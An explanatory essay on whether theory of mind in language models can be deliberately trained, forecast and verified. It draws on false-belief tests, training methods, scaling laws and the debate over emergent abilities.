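# Can engineers deliberately produce AI with theory of mind? Predicting social capabilities from training

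## Theory of mind, model training and three questions about predictability

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use those attributions to predict what they will do. A person uses it when they see a colleague walk towards last week's meeting room and conclude that she missed the message about the change. Psychologists have studied the capacity in children and apes for about half a century. More recently, they and computer scientists have tested for it in large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Several of them answer questions about other people's beliefs better than chance, although no programmer wrote a rule for doing so. This is a practical problem for developers who want such an ability or worry about it, because most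 of their training methods specify something else and the ability may or may not appear as a by-product.

### The term and its neighbours

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions about behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor failing to reach some bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from a single problem. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that Sarah attributed a purpose to the actor, along with some knowledge of how to achieve it. But they noted that Sarah had dealt with out-of-reach objects all her life, so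 she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. They conceded that they could not decide between these explanations from this first experiment. The same doubt applies even more strongly to any language model that passes a test of this sort, because it is trained to complete familiar sequences.

Premack later explained the term as meaning that the ape uses states of mind both to predict and to explain behaviour, a explanation quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001). The standard test for language models covers only prediction. Applied to a model, "theory of mind" therefore means that its output changes in the right way with what another agent knows or believes, and does not imply that the model has experiences.

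Theory of mind is one of several social capabilities, or abilities to deal well with other agents, which also include cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) cites psychological work suggesting that reasoning about beliefs may help people to cooperate and even to persuade. But social ability doesn't always require theory of mind, because much of social life relies on norms, conventions and common ground, as *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) points out. A shop assistant can be polite to a customer without thinking about what the customer believes. Theory of mind can also involve beliefs nested inside one another, as in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". Premack and Woodruff put the limit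 of what people can comfortably follow at about four such steps, but almost all the controlled work on language models tests only the first.

### One story in four versions

An observer who knows where a person's book is can predict where he will look for it, as long as his beliefs are true. His beliefs make a visible difference only when they are wrong, so psychologists settled on the false-belief task. In this task, someone in a story moves an object while a character is away, and the child is asked where the character thinks it is or will look for it. In Wimmer and Perner's version from the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. None of the three-to-four-year-olds in their sample pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Call and Tomasello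 (2008) reviewed thirty years of experiments on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand the goals and knowledge of others, but no evidence at that time that they understand false beliefs.

Researchers give language models the task in writing. In one story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts a book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. In the false-belief version, he goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while he is away. In the true-belief control, he watches her move it before he leaves. In both versions he comes back wanting to read, and the last sentence stops just before the book's location. That sentence contains either an explicit cue, which names a mental state ("Sean thinks the book is in the"), or an implicit cue, which names only an action ("Sean goes to get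 the book from the").

For both cues, the right answer is the box if Sean missed the move and the basket if he saw it. The table compares this with three rules that ignore whether he was there.

| Story | Cue | Right answer | Always "box" | Always "basket" | "Box" after "thinks", "basket" after "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Explicit | Box | Right | Wrong | Right |
| False belief | Implicit | Box | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
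| True belief | Explicit | Basket | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| True belief | Implicit | Basket | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each rule passes two of the four versions because it ignores Sean's whereabouts. For a given cue, it gives the same answer to both stories, and that answer is right for exactly one of them. A system that uses no information about Sean therefore scores 50%. With only false-belief stories, a system that always names the first location would get full marks, so experimenters include the true-belief control to detect that rule.

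Passing all four versions is better evidence, but not proof. A system could learn to name the first location when the story contains "while he is away" and the second when it contains "watches", and it would score 100% on this story until somebody changed the wording.

### The 192 passages

In 2022, Trott and colleagues wrote twelve scenarios like Sean's, each in sixteen versions, for a total of 192 passages. The sixteen versions come from four choices with two options each: whether the character sees the move, whether the cue is explicit or implicit, which location the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last. Each passage mentions both locations exactly twice. A model that simply favours the location mentioned first, or the one mentioned last, therefore scores 50% on the false-belief stories and 50% on the true-belief stories. Each row of the table above represents 48 of the 192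 passages.

Researchers score a model on these passages by reading off the probability it gives to each location as the next word. The usual measure, in the form that Rivière and colleagues give it, is the log-odds

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

where "start" is the object's first location and "end" its last. Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.03. The ratio is 2 and the log-odds are 1. A positive value counts as choosing the start, which is correct in a false-belief story and wrong in a true-belief one. The remaining 0.91 went to other words, and the score ignores them.

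This number can be used to measure both accuracy and sensitivity. Accuracy depends only on its sign, while sensitivity depends on whether it shifts with what the character saw. A model with log-odds of 3 when Sean is absent and 1 when he is present is sensitive to his knowledge, since it leans less towards the box once he has seen the move, but it still gets the second story wrong. Papers that use the same passages can therefore present more or less favorable results depending on which of the two measures they report.

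The set comes with a human baseline. The 2022 study recruited 1,156 people online and gave each of them a single passage. The 613 people kept in the analysis answered correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% for all participants. Most of those excluded had failed check questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. There were good reasons to exclude them, since most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that people were not reading. But the higher figure therefore compares models with attentive readers, not with people in general.

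Three studies from 2026 reuse the passages. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave them to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17, and Rivière and colleagues followed two model families through training. The models range from 14 million to roughly 70 billion parameters, and none of the studies included closed frontier systems. Researchers can sometimes check whether the test was in an open model's training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI, and found no copy of the passages. The passages have been public for years, and outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data for them.

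Psychologists disagree about how much a false-belief task measures. The task doesn't test understanding of emotions or intentions, and a person can fail it through lack of attention or self-control. Rivière and colleagues cite work in which scores correlate poorly with other measures of theory of mind, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite high test-retest reliability and links with everyday skills such as spotting lies. Both findings can be true of people, but neither automatically applies to a language model, which may lack the abilities that usually accompany a passing score in a child.

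### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and takes the most data. Developers start from a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. The network reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really followed:

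$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

After each batch of text, an algorithm works out how much every parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts them all in the direction that lowers it. The formula has no term for beliefs, but next-word prediction could still lead to belief tracking in at least one way. Novels, court reports and gossip are full of people acting on bad information, and a model that keeps track of who saw what can predict some of those sentences better. However, training equally favours any simple association between words that predicts the text just as well.

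Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on examples of the desired answers. Developers collect prompts, write or select a good reply to each, and usually apply the same loss, but only to the reply's tokens. A developer who wanted better belief tracking could include Sean's story with "in the box" as the reply. The model then becomes more likely to produce replies similar to those in the collection. The examples don't determine which similarity the network learns, so it might generalise from what Sean saw or from the reply naming the book's original location.

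Preference optimisation works from comparisons. For each prompt there are two replies, and a person or another model has marked one as better. In older recipes developers first train a separate reward model on these judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

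Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Raters tend to prefer replies that fit what the user meant, so this stage could plausibly strengthen some kind of perspective-taking, though it could also just teach a pleasant tone.

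Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, the program checks the final answer, and training raises the probability of attempts that passed. Mathematics and programming suit the method because their answers are easy to check. Answers to false-belief stories are also easy to check, since the program only has to look for "box". In the basic form of the method, the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reached "box" by a shortcut (a surface rule that yields right answers without the reasoning the task is meant to test) earns the same reward as one that worked out what Sean knew.

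Developers combine these stages differently. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, the Llama 3 instruct models through SFT and DPO, and the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 through SFT alone. Comparing "base" with "instruct" models across families therefore groups together models that were trained in different ways.

### What stays hidden

In all four stages, engineers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but not what the parameters end up computing. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, writes in an explainer that a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed". If emergence means the appearance of an ability that nobody specified, nearly everything a neural network can do is emergent. The claim that abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale is narrower and more contested.

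Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Trott and colleagues complain that most providers of closed models do not publish a model's size, how much text it was trained on, or whether and how they fine-tuned it, so outsiders cannot connect an ability with its likely causes. Publishing everything removes this obstacle but not the technical one. The makers of OLMo 2 have released its data, its code and copies saved during training, but researchers still had to run the 192 passages through it to learn how it handles beliefs.

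CSET notes that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability but rarely that it lacks one, because a new way of prompting may reveal a capability that earlier testers missed. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step improved its mathematical performance without further training.

### Control, forecasting and verification

People who ask whether AI abilities are "predictable" may have any of three questions in mind.

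The question of control is whether a team can deliberately raise the ability above what the same model would otherwise have had, by changing the data, the objective or something else. The question of forecasting is whether the team can correctly predict, within a stated margin, how much of the ability will appear before it starts the expensive training run. For verification, the team has to establish what the trained model can do, including on stories unlike those in its training.

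Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on ten thousand stories in which an object moves while its owner is out, and accuracy on new stories of the same kind rises from 55% to 95%. This shows that the team can raise the score, but not that it can predict the result of training. Before the run it might just as well have guessed 70%, and it cannot yet say what the same recipe would do to a model ten times larger. The team also doesn't know what the model has learned. The right answer in every training story was the object's first location, so a model that learned to always name the first location would produce the same result. The team could quickly check for this by adding true-belief stories, in which the owner sees the object move, to the test.

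A real model has shown a pattern like the one in this invented example. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that at the end of pretraining, before any fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 45 of 48 explicit false-belief passages correctly (0.938) but only 9 of 48 explicit true-belief passages (0.188). A tester who used only the false-belief passages would have reported near-perfect belief tracking. Across both groups, the model scored 56%, not far above what it would score by ignoring the character altogether.

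Being able to forecast a capability also leaves the other two questions open. A team might correctly extrapolate from its smaller models that the next one will do better on false-belief stories, yet have no way to raise that ability except by making the whole model bigger. And a company that downloads a finished model and tests it carefully may know very well what the model does, despite having had no part in producing it and no chance to predict its behavior.

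Verification has a special position because claims of control and foresight both rely on test scores as evidence. If a score measures a shortcut, the team has controlled or predicted only the shortcut. How demanding verification must be depends on the claim. The maker of a tutoring system wants to show that the system tracks beliefs, and varied tests with proper controls can provide much of the evidence. A developer who fears that a model could use this ability to manipulate people may need to show that it is weak or missing, which is the hardest kind of result to establish by testing.

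## Why abilities can appear without warning

Before a large training run, developers can often forecast the model's loss (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) to within a few per cent or better. Forecasting whether the model will solve a particular task is much harder, so a team can plan a run in detail without knowing which abilities the model will have.

### Forecasting the loss

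The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, its data or its computing budget. The simplest version is a straight line between logarithms:

$$\log L = a + b \log C, \qquad b < 0$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ the compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications of training. Developers train several small models, fit $a$ and $b$ to the results, and use the fit to predict the loss at the large model's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^b$. With $b = -0.05$ that factor is 0.89, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 11%. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, and other researchers soon found similar laws in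 other domains.

The straight line can't go on for ever, since it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and no model can predict every next word that people write. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the version with a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Leaving out the floor can spoil a forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares both versions on Pythia, a family of open models, by fitting them to the smaller models and extrapolating to those with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The straight line put the loss of the largest model 0.50 nats too low (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, its average error was 22%, against 6% for the version with a floor.

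With a good set-up, the forecasts can be very accurate. Marin, a community that trains language models in the open, fitted a scaling law to the smaller models of its Delphi series and registered a prediction of the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and took $10^{23}$ FLOPs to train. The model card, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. This is Marin's own account, but a prediction registered in advance is much better evidence than a curve fitted to known results. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports similar accuracy for models of up to 7 billion parameters on new mixtures of training data, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

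Other set-ups predict less accurately. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from models of 14 and 30 million parameters to models of 60 to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8%. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the best-known formula, from the 2022 Chinchilla study. The formula fits a full set of runs well, but when it is fitted only to the low-compute runs, its predictions for the high-compute ones get worse as the gap in compute grows, up to the fiftyfold gap tested. The stated margins may also be too small. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of the fit. A careful team can therefore achieve Marin's 0.2%, but a team shouldn't expect it from copying the formula alone.

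### From loss to test scores

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not determine the score on a given task. The loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on any one ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires the model to keep track of a character's belief, and that learning to do this raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.9. The average loss then falls by $\ln(0.9/0.5)/10{,}000$, or about 0.00006 nats. If the total loss is 2.5 nats, a forecast error of 0.2% is 0.005 nats, about 85 times as large as that drop. A team with a forecast as good as Marin's could not tell from the loss whether its model had learned to track beliefs.

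A test score also depends on how the right answer compares with the wrong one. In the false-belief version of Sean's story, the right answer is "box". A small model might give "box" a probability of 0.03 and "basket" 0.04, and a larger one 0.12 and 0.16. The loss on the right answer has dropped from 3.5 to 2.1 nats because the larger model is better at predicting that some container comes next. But it still gives the wrong container a higher probability, by the same ratio as before.

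Converting loss to probability adds another distortion. Probability equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this function is steeper where the loss is small. A drop in loss from 3.0 to 2.9 raises the probability from 0.050 to 0.055, while a drop from 0.3 to 0.2 raises it from 0.74 to 0.82. The same improvement in loss can therefore be invisible on a hard task and obvious on a task the model has nearly mastered.

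Developers can still try to forecast scores with a second formula that links them to loss or compute. Marin does this for benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, but social tasks need separate fits. Forecasts of scores don't seem to extrapolate as far as forecasts of loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tries to predict the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's score on one benchmark from models trained with less compute. The predictions became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and even then the error was around 10% at best.

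### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea that some scores cannot be forecast. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from the smaller models.

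Wei and colleagues collected examples from published results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, where the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. Wei's team concluded that the threshold belongs to a particular combination of model and data, and that better data could lower it. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its makers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but greater scale turned out to be enough, as Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

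The reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$. Then the probability $p(N)$ of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. But if the test gives credit only when all $k$ tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is

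$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^k$$

The same arithmetic applies to any test that requires several right answers in a row. If accuracy per item rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of getting four independent items all right rises from 0.13 to 0.66.

| Accuracy per item | Chance of four out of four | Chance of ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
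| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

In the last column, a model that has improved from 0.5 to 0.7 per item still looks incapable. A small test makes this worse. If a model's true chance of a fully correct answer is 0.006, it has a 55% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make the ability look completely absent on a graph.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, the jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, and the improvement became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign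 of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases Wei had listed. For LaMDA, replacing multiple-choice accuracy with the squared error of the model's probabilities made the jumps disappear.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They measured the loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they said this didn't let them predict the scale at which the score would jump. That objection still has some force, because an answer with even one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum. A developer who wants to forecast the strict score has to forecast $p$ first, and any error in $p$ grows when it is converted to the strict score. If $p$ is forecast at 0.90, give or take 0.03, the predicted chance of getting four items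 all right ranges from 0.57 to 0.75.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a bad assumption for false-belief tests. A strict tester might give credit only if a model gets all four versions of Sean's story right. A model that always answers "box" has an accuracy of 0.5 per item, so the formula gives it a 6% chance of passing, but its real chance is zero. If it learns one more version, its accuracy rises to 0.75 and its chance of passing is still zero.

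In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper is more careful. It states that language models may have real emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be artefacts.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most graphs in this dispute show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix such things as the initial weights and the order of the data. On some tasks, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The share of successful runs rises gradually as models grow, but a graph with only one run per size can still show a sudden jump.

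Suppose a small model has a 0.2 chance of acquiring the ability, a medium one 0.5 and a large one 0.8, and many teams each train one model of each size. About a third of the teams will find the ability in their medium and large models but not in their small one, and another third will find it only in their large one. Both groups would be wrong to report a threshold, because the chance of acquiring the ability rises steadily with size.

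Zhao and colleagues could do hundreds of runs because they used very small networks. For addition, they did 200 runs at each size, each with a different random seed, training on sums with up to 35 digits and testing on 40 digits. They varied the depth from 1 to 12 layers and, separately, the width. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums and a group that didn't. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy grew more gradually. They did find one real threshold, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs suddenly began to appear. But most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so someone who trained a single network at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

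On a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained networks with 250 random seeds at each size. With the same data and settings, performance jumped sharply as the network grew for seed 93 but followed a nearly straight line for seed 205. Over part of the size range, wider networks did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

To get closer to real language models, the team took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mix. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%,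 their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached that level at 10%. These runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they only approximate independent training. The clusters also differed mainly in whether the models could answer in the right format, which is a modest skill.

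The experiment most relevant to belief tracking is about grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, the correct English rule, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the second rule wrongly turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy, and the team varied how many of these had a structure that favours the correct rule.

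When 90% of the statements were of this kind, three-layer networks scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks were consistent. Most reached 100% accuracy, but a few were consistently wrong and scored 0%. Raising the proportion of these statements to 100% did not eliminate the failures.

A reader of Schaeffer's paper will ask whether strict scoring created the clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures. For addition they took the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over the test set $X$:

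$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\max_i\, L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

This number changes smoothly as the network improves, since it has no cut-off between right and wrong, yet the two clusters were still there. They also appeared in the ordinary loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$), and in the loss on the grammar test, so they were not just a result of scoring by the worst token, which is arguably a severe measure. The loss also separated groups of weak models that had looked alike in accuracy. The general training loss of the same 80 runs had only one peak, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have seen 80 nearly identical models.

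### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

If runs differ in whether they learn a skill, they may also differ in when they learn it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs with different seeds, and each run has 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

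They gave each model a short prompt $x$ with one correct next token $y^*$. In the repetition task, for instance, the prompt contains a string and then the same string again without its last character, which the model has to supply. They defined the point of emergence as the first training step at which the correct token is the model's most probable one:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\,\}$$

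Larger models reached this point earlier on average, and more of them reached it. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the repetition task, while some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for most of the training, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. Since probability is continuous, strict scoring cannot explain this jump either.

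Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause in the attention heads. Transformers, the networks behind all these language models, contain many such heads. At each position in the text, a head weights the earlier tokens and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. To repeat a string, one head can attend to the preceding token while another attends to the matching place in the first copy. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly, and after it they had these two patterns.

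To test whether attention patterns caused the jump, the team took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, although the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. So shortly before the jump, the model could already use the information but had not yet learned where in the text to find it.

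Experiments with artificial data support this explanation. In one task, small transformers had to predict how a row of coloured cells changes from one step to the next when each cell depends only on its neighbours. With rows of 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the relevant cells, progress began after about 100 training steps. Without this help, the networks took longer to start improving on longer rows, even though the rule was just as simple.

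This also suggests how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss changes smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favour Michaud and colleagues' earlier idea that a model learns a great many separate skills, each abruptly. The skills arrive at different times and each has a tiny effect on the average loss, so the overall curve is smooth.

The Pythia results should be read with some caution. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Each result comes from a single prompt, and when the team tried several repetition prompts, only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters solved all of them. The step at which performance jumped also varied between prompts, so even for a task this easy, it is a simplification to say that the model learned to repeat strings at step $t$. The patching experiment went back only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show how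 long the rest of the mechanism had been in place.

### From copying strings to tracking beliefs

None of these tasks is social. In the one that comes closest, Pythia must predict that if Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something away, Mary receives it. But a model can solve this by finding the name that has appeared only once, without attributing beliefs to anyone. The models are also small. The largest in Zhao's experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

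Belief tracking nevertheless presents the same ambiguity as the grammar experiment. A model trained only on false-belief stories can answer correctly by tracking what the character saw or by always naming the first location. If belief tracking behaves like grammar, two models trained on the same stories could learn different rules and have the same training loss. A team could find out by training with ten seeds instead of one and testing every model on the true-belief controls. If different seeds did produce different rules, a low score from a single small model would be weak evidence that models of its size cannot learn to track beliefs, since another seed might have succeeded.

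It is less clear whether attention is the bottleneck for belief tracking. To answer a question about Sean, a model has to connect the last sentence with an earlier clause about him leaving the room, and the experiments with artificial data suggest that such links get harder to learn as the text gets longer. But the artificial tasks used fixed positions, while the relevant clause can appear anywhere in a story, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that patterns that depend on content may behave differently. Rivière and colleagues found that false-belief performance appeared late in training, which is consistent with an attention bottleneck but also with several other explanations.

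Developers of frontier models can't repeat their largest training run ten times to see how often an ability appears, but they can repeat small runs and measure how the share that produce the ability changes with model size. If nearly every small run produces it, the random seed of the final run probably matters little. If only three in ten do, a forecast should estimate both the chance that the large model will acquire the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

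## What tests of finished models show

Outsiders rarely learn how a company trained its model, but anyone with access to the finished model can test it with questions. Most of the public argument about theory of mind in language models rests on such tests. It began in early 2023 with OpenAI models that are now long out of date, but the objections raised that year still apply to tests of newer models.

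### Kosinski's forty stories

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologist Michal Kosinski proposed that models could pick up theory of mind while learning to predict human writing, so developers may not need to build it in. He tested this with 40 false-belief stories. Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch, because the models might have seen the classic stories in training.

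Half of the stories follow the familiar pattern in which someone moves an object while another character is out. The other half are unexpected-contents tasks, in which a character finds a closed container with a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. The model then has to continue three sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks in, so the right word is "popcorn". Another begins "She believes that the bag is full of", and the right word is "chocolate". The third doesn't mention belief. Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to complete "She loves eating".

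Kosinski's tests ruled out some shortcuts. The bag story uses the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often. Every story also had a mirror version, such as a bag of chocolate with a popcorn label, and a model got credit only if it answered all six questions across the two versions correctly. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Kosinski shuffled the words of this story in 10,000 ways. GPT-3.5 solved only 11% of the shuffled versions, so it must have used more than word counts. When Kosinski added to the unshuffled story a scene in which Mark moves the cat in front of John, the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to John looking in the basket fell from 80% to 10%.

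Models from before 2020 solved almost none of the stories. The first GPT-3 solved about 40%, its January 2022 successor solved 70%, its November 2022 successor solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95% in March 2023.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a harder test. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and mirror versions of all four, and a model had to solve all eight to pass. The November 2022 model, which had scored 90% on the earlier test, scored 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. Part of the drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. If errors were independent, a model that solved 82% of the individual stories would pass 20% of the tasks, and one that solved 96.5% would pass 75%. The two models may therefore have been closer in ability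 than their scores suggest. Even so, the original 90% gave no way to predict how the older model would handle characters who knew the truth.

### Ullman's transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a detail in each of Kosinski's examples so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. He tested GPT-3.5, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's study.

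In the simplest alteration, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her. Yet after "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. After "She loves eating", it correctly favored "popcorn", with 58% to 36% for "chocolate". The two sentences are supposed to measure the same belief, but the model's answers were incompatible. An early version of Ullman's paper reported a wrong answer to the second sentence too. He later traced this to a typing error, an extra space before "Sam finds the bag" that made "chocolate" more likely than "popcorn".

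The table gives the results for all eight alterations. Each number is the probability of the answer that was right in the original story but no longer fits the altered one. The indirect sentence is "She loves eating" in the bag story and a sentence about where the character will look in the cat story.

| Change to the story | Answer that no longer fits | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the indirect sentence |
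|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and Sam believes her | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | First container | 97% | 74% |
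| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | First container | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% | 54% |

The last row is perhaps the most damaging. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so he should look for it there. Ullman suspected that the model had picked up a pattern from many similar stories, in which people look for things in the wrong place.

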